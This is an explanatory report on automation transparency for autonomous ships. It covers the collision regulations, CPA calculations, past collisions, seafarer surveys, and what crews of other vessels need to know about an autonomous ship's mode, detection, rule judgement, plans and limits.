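# Automation transparency in autonomous ships: making a ship's intentions clear to the crews of other vessels

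## Autonomous ships, the collision rules and the meaning of transparency

An autonomous ship can, to a varying degree, operate without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Software on board combines radar, camera and satellite data, calculates how other vessels are moving and steers accordingly. Most of those vessels have people on the bridge, and will for decades. The watchkeeper, the officer in charge of navigation on such a vessel, must judge from several miles away whether the autonomous ship has detected their vessel and how it will respond. Automation transparency is the degree to which people can tell which mode an automated system is in, what it has detected, how it has assessed the situation and what it will do next.

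### Who supervises the ship

In 2018 IMO began to review how its conventions would apply to such ships, which it sorted into four degrees of autonomy. On a degree one ship, seafarers on board run the ship with the help of automated processes, some of which may run unsupervised at times. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship while seafarers stay aboard, ready to take over. At degree three, the ship is still controlled from elsewhere, but nobody is aboard. At degree four, the ship's own operating system makes the decisions.

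A single ship can move between these degrees of autonomy during one voyage. Thomas Porathe pointed out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019) that it might carry officers who stand watch by day and leave the long night passages to the software. Staff in a remote operations centre ashore might follow the ship's sensors and wake an officer when something unexpected happens, or they might have access to the autopilot and steer the ship themselves. Porathe therefore defines a ship as "in autonomous mode" when a computer program navigates, takes decisions and carries them out, whether the person responsible is on the bridge, in a cabin or in an office ashore. This definition suits the crews of other vessels, since a watchkeeper five miles off cannot see where that person is.

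Much of this automation is already in common use. On most of the inshore route from Bergen to Kirkenes, the Norwegian coastal express's autopilot follows a planned track and makes the turns without an officer's confirmation. An officer must still be there to look out for other vessels and deal with them. Full autonomy means giving that job to a collision avoidance system, the software that detects a risk of collision and chooses a manoeuvre.

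In May 2026, as IMO completed its voluntary MASS Code for autonomous ships, The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) described these ships as still in their infancy. Its example is the *Zhi Fei*, the first ship to make a fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. The Norwegian *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric ship that carries 120 containers, has had a slower start. The plan in 2019 was to test it with a crewed bridge, then move the bridge onto the quay and control the ship from there, and go autonomous in 2022. It began commercial voyages that year with a crew still aboard. Its home waters are narrow and crowded with gas carriers, pleasure boats and kayaks. In 2015 the local vessel traffic service (VTS), the shore station that monitors and advises ships, asked ships 623 times to change their planned routes. In France, operators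 at an engineering school near Paris have steered the 80-metre *VN Rebel* by remote control off Toulon.

### How two ships avoid each other

Suppose a crewed cargo ship is steering north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). An autonomous container ship 6 miles to the west of it and 6 miles to the north is steering east at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, both will reach the same spot in half an hour.

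Navigators describe such an encounter with two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither alters course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. Write r for the autonomous ship's position relative to the crewed ship and v for its relative velocity, each as an east and a north component. Then

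TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

Here r is (−6, 6) miles and v is (12, −12) knots, so TCPA is 144/288, or half an hour, and CPA is zero. A radar computer repeats this calculation continuously. An officer without one can watch the other ship's compass bearing. If it hardly changes while the distance shrinks, there is a risk of collision. In the example, the autonomous ship stays to the north-west as it approaches. Both methods work only while both ships hold a steady course and speed, as Irving (1983) explained in *The Dover Strait Traffic Separation Scheme and the Collision Regulations*. As soon as either ship turns, the result is no longer valid, and the observer has to wait for the turn to finish before starting again.

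The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs), then determine what the two ships must do. IMO's *COLREG* (2026) is the latest edition. The core of the rules is much older. In 1840 Trinity House in London drew up a rule that steamships on crossing courses should turn to starboard (right) and pass each other port side to port side, and mariners still expect that turn.

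Under Rule 15, when two power-driven ships cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its own starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid crossing ahead. In the example, the crewed ship is off the autonomous ship's starboard bow, so the autonomous ship is the give-way ship and the crewed ship the stand-on ship. Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for another vessel to notice readily by eye or on radar, and officers should avoid a succession of small changes.

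Suppose the autonomous ship waits until 20 minutes before a collision, when the two ships are about 5.7 miles apart, and then turns 5 degrees to starboard. The closest point of approach (CPA) grows from zero to a quarter of a mile, and the other ship's crew will probably not notice the turn. A 30-degree turn gives a CPA of about a mile and a half. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, recommends aiming for 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters, but the COLREGs don't specify a distance for "early" or an angle for "substantial".

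When the crewed ship is the stand-on ship, Rule 17 requires its watchkeeper to hold course and speed at first. They may act alone once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, though in a crossing they should, if circumstances allow, avoid turning to port for a ship on their own port side. They must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision by itself. Deciding when they may or must act is difficult because it depends on a judgement about the other ship, and for most of the encounter the watchkeeper can base that judgement only on its past movement.

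Rule 2 complicates this scheme. It holds a crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires, and it allows departures from the rules when these are necessary to avoid immediate danger, leaving the officer to judge when that is. Ordinary practice also varies from place to place. An officer of the *Stena Carisma*, a ferry that ran between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at over 30 knots, told Porathe that they always kept clear of everything that moved, whatever the rules, because the ship was so fast and manoeuvrable. In such waters, software that always kept its course and speed as the stand-on ship would be correct but would surprise people who know the local habits.

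Rule 19 applies in or near restricted visibility when ships cannot see one another, and it has no stand-on ship. Each ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, take avoiding action "in ample time". As far as possible, it must not turn to port for a ship forward of its beam unless it is overtaking that ship. The rule defines neither a safe speed nor the visibility at which it begins to apply. It was written for human eyesight, but an autonomous ship may carry infrared cameras that work when people cannot see. If a fog bank lies between the two ships of the example, the watchkeeper may apply Rule 19 while the software classifies the visibility differently and applies Rules 15 to 17. The watchkeeper then expects both ships to manoeuvre, while the software plans for only one to do so.

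*Safety of autonomous shipping* (Porathe, 2019), another discussion paper, argues against putting numbers on terms such as "early" in the collision rules, although numbers would help programmers. Porathe's reasons are that a quantified text would be very long and would still miss cases, that ships and seamanship change, and that courts need wording they can interpret. Porathe would keep the rules general and make the software precise. This is persuasive as a legal argument, but it makes the watchkeeper's job harder, because precise software needs a figure for "early" and each manufacturer may choose its own. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a Swedish study of varying algorithms in traffic, starts from the premise that the parameters controlling how a ship avoids a close-quarters situation may differ with the type of algorithm and its settings. Two autonomous ships could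 therefore both comply with the COLREGs and turn at quite different distances.

### What a crewed ship already shows

Crews have always had more than movement to judge another ship by, since a ship with people on the bridge communicates through several other channels, most of them older than radar.

| Channel | What another watchkeeper learns | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Sidelights and masthead lights | Which side of the ship is facing them (red for port, green for starboard). Ships of 50 metres or more also carry two white masthead lights, the after one higher, and the gap between them changes as the ship turns | Heading only, at night or in poor visibility |
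| Day shapes: black balls, cones, cylinders and diamonds | A special condition, such as being at anchor, fishing, or having little room to turn because of deep draught | Small, and hard to see from far off |
| Whistle signals under Rule 34 | One short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard", two mean to port, three mean the engines are running astern. Five or more express doubt about the other ship's intentions or actions | Carries a mile or two |
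| VHF radio | Anything the two officers tell each other, including plans | Language, mistaken identity, misunderstanding |
| AIS (Automatic Identification System), a radio broadcast | Identity, position, course and speed, refreshed every few seconds | Many small craft lack it; it reports present movement and no planned turn |

Even the whistle signals a turn that is already under way. Crews can tell each other their later plans only by radio, which is also the channel that depends most on two people understanding each other. On 1 July 2017 the bulk carrier *Huayang Endeavour* and the tanker *Seafrontier* collided in the Dover Strait after talking on VHF, though nobody was hurt. According to Port Technology's *MAIB Reports on Dover Strait Vessel Crash* (2018), investigators from the British Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found that the conversation had left the two bridge teams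 with conflicting understandings. The MAIB's report records that the night was clear, visibility was good, and the *Huayang Endeavour*'s master was at the radar, doing the collision avoidance in person.

The other channels can also be missed or misread. Irving complained that the black cylinder for a deep-draught ship, which need be only 0.6 metres across, looks insignificant above a supertanker's bridge even at close range. A ship that ought to keep clear may not notice it until the two are too close. The equivalent night signal, three red lights, works much better because observers can see the red glow before they can count the lamps. A ship's heading can mislead too. Cross-Channel hovercraft could drift as much as 25 degrees off their heading in a side wind. Irving drew a case in which a ship and a hovercraft each have the other on the port side and appear to be passing clear but are on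 a collision course, and under Rule 15 both would stand on.

An autonomous ship can carry the lights and shapes, sound the whistle and broadcast on AIS as well as any other ship, but receiving signals is harder. The Maritime Executive reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or VHF calls, and that the code does not currently require them to. The watchkeeper in the example could give five blasts to express doubt, get no response and not know whether the software had registered them.

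### The *St. Germain* and the *Artardi*

Porathe's main example of one bridge misreading another is an old collision off the French coast between two fully crewed ships. The ferry *St. Germain* had left Dunkirk for Dover. The bulk carrier *Artardi*, which Porathe spells *Adarte*, was heading north-east through the Dover Strait in its lane of the traffic separation scheme, a pair of one-way lanes for ships passing through. Rule 10 requires a ferry to cross those lanes as nearly as practicable at a right angle. Instead of going straight across, the *St. Germain* turned slowly to port. Its captain meant to run south-west in the inshore zone, along the outside of the lanes, until the traffic cleared.

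The pilot on the *Artardi* recognised the radar echo as the Dunkirk–Dover ferry and assumed that it would cross ahead, as that ferry normally did. On that assumption there was a risk of collision and the *Artardi*, with the ferry on its starboard side, was the give-way ship. The pilot began turning to starboard in small steps to pass behind the ferry. The crew of the *St. Germain* did not notice the turns and kept turning to port. The starboard turns were taking the *Artardi* out of its lane and into the ferry's path, and the ships collided.

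Porathe, following a Nautical Institute handbook, dates the accident to 1972 and says the ferry sank with the loss of several passengers. Other sources contradict both the date and the sinking. On 5 March 1979 a member of the British Parliament asked about the collision, and a minister replied that a British and French safety group would discuss it later that month (Hansard, 1979). Dover Ferry Photos' *MV Saint Germain*, a history compiled by ferry enthusiasts, dates the collision to 21 February 1979 and reports two dead and four injured. The ferry was badly damaged but was repaired and stayed in service until 1988. The casualty figures come from that site alone. The year is secure, partly because the 1972 regulations, including the Rule 10 that the captain was trying to obey, came into force only in July 1977.

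The corrected date makes the case more instructive. By then the lanes were compulsory for ships of all nations, and both Britain and France were watching the strait by radar. Even so, *The Recent Casualty Record in the Dover Strait* (Dare and Lewison, 1980) counted six collisions in the area in the first half of 1979, a rate not seen since 1969. Irving never mentions the *St. Germain* but describes the danger in general terms. A ferry in the inshore zone that finds traffic in its way can turn to port and wait. This seems the best choice because the ferry and the through ship then pass quickly in opposite directions, but they pass starboard side to starboard side. If the through ship's officers believe the ferry is about to cross, Rule 15 tells them to turn to starboard, and a collision becomes likely. They cannot know the ferry's plan until the ferry has carried it out.

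The pilot's small turns made matters worse because each was too slight to notice and disturbed the steady track that the ferry's officers would have needed to work out where the *Artardi* was going. Ships have continued to make such turns since the 1970s. On 8 December 2022, the cargo ferry *Commodore Goodwill* and the fishing vessel *L'Ecume II* were approaching each other off Jersey when, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Commodore Goodwill v L'Ecume II* (2026), the ferry's officer of the watch made two small alterations to starboard that left only a small closest point of approach (CPA). The ships collided and the three men on the fishing vessel died.

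In a comment about the *St. Germain* on the enthusiasts' site, a passenger recalls heavy fog and a calm sea. If that is right, Rule 19 applied, neither ship had the right to stand on, and the pilot was wrong about the governing rule as well as the ferry's plan. In Porathe's account, the pilot identified the ferry on radar, which would fit with fog. But the report of fog is one person's recollection, and the passenger gives an impossible date, 29 February 1979.

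Either way, the pilot identified the ship correctly but wrongly inferred the rest from its usual behaviour. A watchkeeper who learns that the ship ahead is autonomous will be tempted to reason the same way.

### What Porathe meant by transparency

Researchers who study how people work with automated systems were already using the phrase "automation transparency" when Porathe applied it to encounters between ships in three 2019 papers, which define it slightly differently. In *Safety of autonomous shipping* it concerns how automation communicates with humans, so that they understand each other and work well together. In the paper on MASS and the COLREGs it means that an autonomous vessel's behaviour has to make sense to the people operating other vessels. *Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships* says that other seafarers should be able to "look into the mind" of the ship, to see whether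 it has detected them and what it intends.

The difference matters for design because behaviour that makes sense needs no message. The autonomous ship in the example could make one large, early turn to starboard, and any officer would understand. Communication can explain behaviour that is unclear on its own, but only to those who receive it. Porathe wants both understandable behaviour and communication, and lists three things the ship should make known: its mode, shown by a purple light or a letter "A" beside its symbol on other ships' charts; its picture of the surroundings, which would also reveal, by omission, the vessels it has failed to detect; and its intentions, shared by sending its planned route.

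One of Porathe's reasons is automation surprise, which occurs when a machine does something its human observers did not expect and cannot explain. Software can track every ship over a long range and may foresee a close-quarters situation hours before a human navigator would. It could then turn when a nearby watchkeeper sees no reason to. In the example, the autonomous ship might alter course at 15 miles because of a third vessel that the crewed ship's radar has not picked up. The manoeuvre would be sound, but the watchkeeper would not know its purpose or whether another would follow. Porathe proposes that the software behave in a humanlike manner, which means giving up some of its advantage in foresight.

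Another reason is anthropomorphism, the tendency to ascribe human traits and intentions to things that are not human. People do this with machines because it is a simple way to understand them. Porathe calls the method faulty but also hopes to make use of it. If seafarers know that autonomous ships always follow the COLREGs, they can learn how these ships behave, and might even find them easier to read than crewed ships, whose officers misunderstand and break rules.

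That hope is the weakest part of the argument, and Porathe half concedes this by noting that in fog, sensors and eyes may indicate different rules. Weber and colleagues also describe variation between algorithms, so nobody can tell when a ship will turn just from knowing that it obeys Rule 16. There is also some tension between asking software to imitate human seamanship and warning people not to treat it as human. The more closely the software imitates seamanship in ordinary encounters, the more confidently a watchkeeper will expect it to do so in an unusual one. Porathe relies mostly on accidents and conversations with officers, though both papers on the COLREGs also cite a 2014 simulator study in which 11 bridge officers, harbour masters, pilots and VTS operators gave broadly positive feedback on the benefits of ships showing their intentions.

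### Two audiences

Porathe was writing about people on other vessels. Operators in a remote operations centre also need to understand the ship, but what serves one group may not serve the other. An operator works with the same ship or fleet every day, has training on its systems and a display built for the purpose, and can override the software. A watchkeeper on a passing ship may have half an hour with it, no training on that make of system, and a dozen other vessels to think about. The watchkeeper also cannot give the autonomous ship orders. VTS officers are closer to the watchkeeper in this respect, since they can advise a ship but do not steer it.

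The same fact therefore calls for different actions from the operator and the watchkeeper. Suppose the software in the example has failed to detect the crewed ship. An operator who learns this should take control and turn the autonomous ship to starboard. A watchkeeper who learns it can move only their own ship, and must hold course and speed until they judge it "apparent", in the words of Rule 17, that the other ship is not going to give way.

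## What a watchkeeper on another ship needs to know, and when

The watchkeeper on the crewed ship can steer, change speed, make signals and call someone. Information about the autonomous ship is useful if it helps them choose among these actions. That includes Porathe's three items, which are the ship's mode, its picture of the surroundings (detection) and its intentions (plan). It also includes the collision rule the software is applying (judgement), which determines who must move, and the conditions under which the software will stop navigating (limits).

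### Mode: who or what is steering

An officer on the bridge, an operator ashore or a computer program may be steering the other ship. Most seafarers don't think this alters the right of way. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 130 people (104 seafarers from two shipping companies, 20 pilots and 6 staff of a training agency) between November 2020 and February 2021 for *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022). Of these, 106 would class an autonomous ship as an ordinary power-driven vessel, with the same duties as any other. Who is steering does affect whom the watchkeeper calls and what reply to expect. An officer on the other bridge can answer a VHF call at once, an operator ashore may answer late, and most current software cannot interpret the call.

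In the same survey, 125 of the 130 respondents wanted autonomous ships to broadcast their mode by AIS or something similar, and 89 wanted special lights or shapes. In *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) showed 223 licensed deck officers the existing collision rules beside proposed amendments, and 72 per cent preferred the version that added an identifying light. Their survey had 50 questions and took 78 minutes on average. Fewer than half of the 562 participants finished it, so the results probably overrepresent officers with an unusual interest in the subject.

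It is less clear what officers would do once they knew a ship was autonomous. In a survey by Miyoshi and colleagues, three quarters of respondents said they would first find out whether a ship was autonomous and then navigate to suit its characteristics. To do that, they would need to know those characteristics, which may differ between makes of software. If they know only that the ship is autonomous, they may keep farther away.

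Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, found signs of this. They gave 110 people a questionnaire with six encounters on a chart (four crossings, an overtaking and a head-on meeting) and labelled the other ship at random as manned, unmanned or unknown. Just before each case, they explained the rule that applied. Another 33 people then sailed similar cases in a simulator. They tended to pass closer to the manned ship than to the unmanned or unidentified ones, although the rule was the same each time and the questionnaire group had rated its trust in automation at 3.6 out of 5. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Two thirds of the questionnaire group were naval cadets, and only five people in it worked in merchant shipping. Still, participants also tended to stay farther from the unidentified ships, which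 points to uncertainty rather than dislike of automation as the cause.

That extra margin could do harm in the crossing between the two cargo ships. The crewed ship is the stand-on ship, and a watchkeeper who edges away at 6 miles changes the course that the software used to plan its turn.

### Detection: whether the software has seen the other ship, and as what

An autonomous ship that has detected a crewed ship and will give way in five minutes looks the same on radar, until it turns, as one that has detected nothing. A watchkeeper who knew that the software had missed their ship would call the operator or the VTS, sound five blasts, and prepare to manoeuvre as soon as Rule 17 allowed. If they knew that it had a good track of their ship, they could keep their course and speed with less worry.

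A watchkeeper needs to know what course and vessel type an autonomous ship's software has recorded for the watchkeeper's ship, as well as whether it has detected that ship. Miyoshi and colleagues note that the two masthead lights on some warships are so close together that people mistake a crossing for a head-on meeting at night, and they ask whether software would correct this mistake. Software that made the same mistake would detect the ship but get its heading wrong.

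Researchers have asked seafarers little about this item. The Japanese survey listed six characteristics that respondents might want to know about autonomous ships, and none of them concerned detection. The nearest evidence is officers' doubt about machine look-outs. When Hannaford and colleagues proposed to let "non-physical" sight and hearing count as a look-out under Rule 5, 56 per cent preferred the existing text, and many commented that cameras and sensors could not do the job. Others preferred the existing text because they thought "all available means" already covered cameras.

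### Judgement: which rule the software is applying

The watchkeeper needs to know how the autonomous ship's software has classified the encounter, because this determines whether to hold course. If the software treats it as a crossing in which the autonomous ship must give way, the crewed ship stands on. If the software treats it as head-on, its plan will assume that both ships turn to starboard. In fog, Rule 19 gives neither ship the right to stand on.

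An autonomous ship and a crewed ship are most likely to differ over which rules apply in fog. Miyoshi and colleagues argue that when an autonomous ship's sensors can pick out a crewed ship whose own crew can see nothing, Rule 19 must still govern both, as it does today when only one of two ships has radar. Two thirds of their respondents saw no need to change the rules. At one company, however, 41 of 47 Japanese seafarers thought the existing rules sufficient, while 24 of 35 non-Japanese seafarers wanted them revised. Since people trained on the same rules disagree about them, a watchkeeper in patchy fog can hardly be sure how an autonomous ship's programmer has interpreted them.

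Watchkeepers who cannot see why a ship is acting as it does tend to assume it is breaking the rules. In a simulator study reported in Baldvinsson's *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2025), seven experienced navigators met a vessel that did not behave as they expected. All seven concluded that it was breaking the rules and had little trust in it. Autonomous ships came up in the interviews only as a hypothetical, so the finding concerns unexpected behaviour in general. But a watchkeeper observing the autonomous ship in the crossing would have the same difficulty, because a ship applying the wrong rule and a ship applying the right one late both keep approaching.

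A watchkeeper at close quarters would also want to know, before deciding which way to turn, whether the manufacturer has allowed the other ship's software to depart from the rules, as Rule 2 permits in immediate danger. In the Japanese survey, 69 of the 130 seafarers said autonomous ships should be allowed to do this, and 61 said they should not. Several of the opponents wrote that such manoeuvres would be unpredictable.

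### Plan: what the ship will do, and when

A watchkeeper who knows an autonomous ship's plan knows how long to wait for it to act. Of the 130 seafarers Miyoshi and colleagues surveyed, two thirds wanted to know when an autonomous ship would turn or slow down, and 76 wanted to know how far off, or how fast, it would have to be to cross ahead of them without turning. Slightly fewer wanted to know about time lags.

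People controlling a ship remotely expressed the same wish. In *Merging Conventionally Navigating Ships and MASS*, Baldauf, Fischer and colleagues had 24 participants, half of them seafarers, work in pairs to take remote control of a simulated 218-metre container ship after its autonomous mode had failed. The participants were unsure what the more than 15 other vessels in the simulation intended. They wanted either to speak to a person in charge or to see what action an automated system was taking or about to take.

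Some of the information watchkeepers want need not be sent at sea. In the Japanese survey, 93 respondents wanted the design guidelines for the ships' programs, which a manufacturer could publish and a college could teach. An officer who had learned the guidelines would know that a given system usually turns at about 5 miles, but not whether a particular ship, with a third vessel on its starboard side, is about to do so.

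### Limits: when the software will hand over or stop

An autonomous ship's plan applies only while its software is navigating. The watchkeeper needs to know what would make the software stop navigating, who would take over, and what the ship would do in the meantime, because these determine how much room to leave. A ship that holds its course for several minutes while an operator ashore takes control looks the same as one that is failing to give way.

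In the Japanese survey, 101 of the 130 respondents wanted to know how autonomous ships navigate in heavy traffic, with more than three vessels involved. This was the most common answer. The steering rules deal with ships two at a time, and crews settle anything more complicated by seamanship. Weather is another concern. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes open-ended answers that Aalberg and Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) collected from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. One respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of over 4 metres if it failed to take the "bad weather route" as crewed ships do. Another asked how a ship would cope with a total power failure. Most of the answers concern automation on the respondents' own ships, so the study is weak evidence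 about encounters. Still, a ship that departs from local practice in heavy weather is a hazard that a passing crew could plan for if they knew about it.

### The crossing, minute by minute

The two cargo ships, one steering 000° and the other 090°, start 8.5 miles apart with half an hour to run. The range shrinks at 12√2 knots, or about 17, so

minutes left = 60 × range in miles / 17

| Minutes left | Range | The watchkeeper's position | Needed by this point |
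|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.5 miles | The bearing is steady, so there is a risk of collision | Mode and limits |
| 21 | 6 miles | Holds course and speed and expects the other ship to act | Detection, judgement and plan |
| 18 | 5 miles | Looks for the turn, if the plan put it here | Confirmation that the turn has begun |
| 11 | 3 miles | Sees no turn and may now act alone under Rule 17 | Any change of mode or plan, at once |

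A watchkeeper needs to know an autonomous ship's mode and limits early because they affect whom to call, whether to fetch the captain, and how much sea room to keep to starboard. Rule 22 requires the masthead lights of a ship of 50 metres or more to be visible at 6 miles, so Miyoshi and colleagues suggest that a watchkeeper should be able to tell an autonomous ship from a crewed one by that distance. Sidelights and all-round lights need to be visible at only 3 miles. If a new mode light had to meet only that standard, a watchkeeper might first see it with 11 minutes left, whereas a data broadcast could arrive much sooner.

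Rule 17 gives no distance at which a failure to give way becomes "apparent", so the 3 miles in the last row is an assumption for the example. Knowing the autonomous ship's plan could make the failure apparent earlier. Suppose the watchkeeper learns at 6 miles that the ship will turn at 5. If it hasn't turned three and a half minutes later, the failure is apparent with 18 minutes left instead of 11.

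Knowing the autonomous ship's plan also guards against both ships manoeuvring at once. If the autonomous ship turned 30 degrees to starboard at a range of 3 miles, the CPA would be about 0.8 miles. If the crewed ship instead slowed from 12 knots to 6 to let the other pass ahead, the CPA would be about 0.9 miles. If both ships did this at the same moment, and the changes took effect immediately, they would pass 0.2 miles apart, because the two manoeuvres would largely cancel each other.

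Hannaford and colleagues proposed amending Rule 17 to require the stand-on ship to act at a CPA of half a mile and a TCPA of 6 minutes, but 83 per cent of the officers preferred the rule without figures. Many wrote that the right moment depends on the place, the weather and the type of ship. The same share rejected a rule that the give-way ship should act at 2 miles in open water and 1 mile in restricted waters. The Nautical Institute recommends those as *passing* distances. In the crossing, starting to act at 2 miles would leave only 7 minutes, so the officers' objection is not surprising.

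The Japanese survey asked whether Rule 8 should have a numerical standard for acting "in ample time", without proposing a figure, and the vote was much closer, with 57 of 130 in favour. Their suggestions included 6, 8 and 12 miles, or 21, 28 and 42 minutes in the crossing, and nobody proposed 2 miles or less. Officers do resist numbers in the rules, but the vote against 2 miles does not show how they would have answered if offered 6. The spread from 6 to 12 miles is a reason to send the plan, because a watchkeeper who expects action at 12 miles will be uneasy long before one who expects it at 6.

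### The view from the traffic centre

A vessel traffic service (VTS) officer can see both ships in an encounter but doesn't steer either of them. For *The Role of VTS Operators in New Maritime Safety Situations*, Baldauf, Kitada and Froholdt (2023) recruited 14 working operators who were attending refresher courses at a simulator centre in Warnemünde, Germany. The operators handled a simulated crossing in the German Bight twice. In the first run, both ships had crews. In the second, someone in a control centre, supposedly in Indonesia, steered the westbound ship and took 15 to 20 seconds to answer calls.

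The paper gives times for two operators. With two crewed ships, both operators made first contact 12 minutes before the closest approach, and at 4 minutes one gave advice and the other an instruction to turn. With the remotely controlled ship, one operator made first contact at 17 minutes and the other again at 12, and both gave an instruction at 8. The earlier action may not be due to remote control. The published distances imply that the ships were closing at about 16 knots in the first run and about 27 in the second, and a faster approach could by itself prompt earlier action. The operators had also just seen a similar encounter.

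The operators' remarks afterwards are more useful than the times. Knowing the ship's mode did not reassure them. The westbound ship had the right of way and only needed to carry on. One operator said that this would have been fine, but expected it to turn and called early to prevent that. The operator thought they had reached an agreement, but later suspected that the order to turn had already gone to the ship. Another wanted to know what criteria the control centre used, such as a standing order to keep a CPA of at least a mile. An operator who gave the ship about 80 per cent of their attention kept wondering whether it had lost its link to shore. Slow replies were also a problem, because other vessels may start talking before the answer comes. Of the five items, the operators knew the ship's mode but not its judgement, plan or limits. Baldauf and colleagues could not tell how much of the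 extra vigilance was due to novelty and would fade.

Traffic centres also have needs that no single ship has. IALA, the international body that develops standards for lighthouses, buoys and VTS, set some out in a working draft, *Implications of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships from a VTS Perspective* (2022). It assumes that every autonomous ship will broadcast whether the master, a remote centre or the automated system on board is currently in command. VTS would have to know each ship's degree of autonomy and deal with several remote centres at once. It should also be able to ask a remote centre to take control of a fully autonomous ship when an unsafe situation is developing. The takeover would change the ship's mode during an encounter, so a watchkeeper who noted "autonomous" half an hour earlier would need an update.

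### Fishing boats and kayaks

A merchant ship with AIS and ECDIS, the electronic chart display on its bridge, could receive all five items as data and display them next to the other ship's symbol. The surveys describe what people on such ships want. Miyoshi and colleagues questioned merchant seafarers and pilots, Hannaford and colleagues questioned deck officers, and the 110 people who answered Conceição and colleagues included one leisure sailor. The needs of fishing crews and paddlers have to be inferred from the rules and from what their boats can do.

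A fishing skipper most needs to know what the autonomous ship has detected, particularly what type of vessel its software has recorded. Suppose a trawler with its net down approaches an eastbound autonomous ship from the north, on the ship's port side. If both were ordinary power-driven vessels, Rule 15 would make the trawler give way. But under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel must keep clear of one engaged in fishing, so the autonomous ship should move. If the software tracks the trawler perfectly on radar but classes it as an ordinary power-driven vessel, each side will wait for the other to give way. The skipper may have no AIS and may be working on deck, so a message on a chart display is unlikely to reach them in time.

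A kayaker has even less equipment. Rule 18's order of precedence doesn't mention craft under oars or paddles, so the rules do not say plainly who gives way. In the five minutes a ship at 12 knots takes to cover a mile, a kayak at 3 knots covers a quarter of a mile. That is enough to clear the path of a ship 20 or 30 metres wide, provided the ship does not turn towards the side the kayaker has chosen. A kayaker therefore most needs to know whether the ship has detected them and whether it will hold its course, and must be able to see or hear both signals from the water. Designers at NTNU have worked on this for a self-driving city ferry. *Automation transparency* explores an external display that would show nearby ships and bystanders what the ferry has perceived, its current state and its next move.

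## Making the manoeuvre itself easy to read

A kayaker, a trawler skipper and the officer on a tanker's bridge need no special equipment to see a ship turn. Designers of an autonomous ship should therefore decide how it manoeuvres before they add any light, message or display.

### Rule 8 and the optimiser

Rule 8 requires a turn to be readily noticeable to another crew, so a turn that prevents a collision can still break the rule if the other crew could not see it. Where there is enough sea room, a change of course alone may be the best action, provided that it is made in good time, is substantial and does not lead to another close-quarters situation.

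Most collision avoidance systems compare many possible courses and speeds, give each a penalty that rises with departure from the planned route and with closeness to other vessels, choose the one with the lowest penalty, and repeat the calculation every few seconds. The penalty does not account for what another crew can see unless the programmer adds a term for it.

A ship that steers θ degrees off its route loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of its progress. For small angles this loss grows with the square of the angle, so a 10° turn loses four times as much as a 5° turn. A program that minimises this loss therefore usually picks the smallest turn that achieves the required passing distance. The further ahead it calculates, the smaller that turn becomes, because a slight change of course made early opens up as much distance as a large one made late. The program can thus meet Rule 16's requirement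 for early action but not its requirement for substantial action. A program that calculates only a few minutes ahead, or ignores other ships until the TCPA falls below a threshold, turns late instead.

Repeated turns come from replanning. Radar bearings fluctuate and the other ship yaws in the swell, so the optimal course shifts by a degree or two from one calculation to the next. A ship that follows every shift makes the series of small alterations that Rule 8 warns against, much as the *Artardi*'s pilot did by hand.

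### Five degrees, thirty or sixty

Take the crossing at a range of 6 miles, with 21 minutes to run. Because the two ships have the same speed, a starboard turn of θ by the autonomous ship swings its motion relative to the crewed ship by exactly half of θ. Before the turn, that relative motion pointed straight at the crewed ship. Afterwards,

CPA = R × sin(θ/2)

relative speed = 24 × sin(45° + θ/2) knots

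where R is the range at the turn. If d is the relative distance covered in three minutes, the change in the bearing that the watchkeeper observes is

tan(bearing change) = d × sin(θ/2) / (R − d × cos(θ/2))

For a 30° turn the CPA is 6 × sin 15°, or 1.55 miles. The relative speed is 20.8 knots, so d is 1.04 miles and the bearing changes by 3.1°. The general formula gives the same CPA, using a relative velocity of (10.4, −18) knots and a TCPA of 0.279 hours. These figures treat the turn as instantaneous, but a cargo ship takes a minute or more to swing, so the bearing would change a little less in the first three minutes.

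| Turn to starboard at 6 miles | CPA | Bearing change in three minutes | Progress east lost by the closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.26 miles | 0.4° | 5 seconds |
| 10° | 0.52 miles | 0.9° | 18 seconds |
| 20° | 1.04 miles | 1.9° | 1 minute |
| 30° | 1.55 miles | 3.1° | 2¼ minutes |
| 60° | 3.00 miles | 6.6° | 6¾ minutes |

A radar computer would not help much with the 5° turn. Weber and colleagues note that the performance standard for these computers allows an error of 0.3 miles in the CPA, and that accuracy can fall further while the other ship is manoeuvring. A CPA of 0.26 miles is within that error, so the watchkeeper could not tell it from a collision course.

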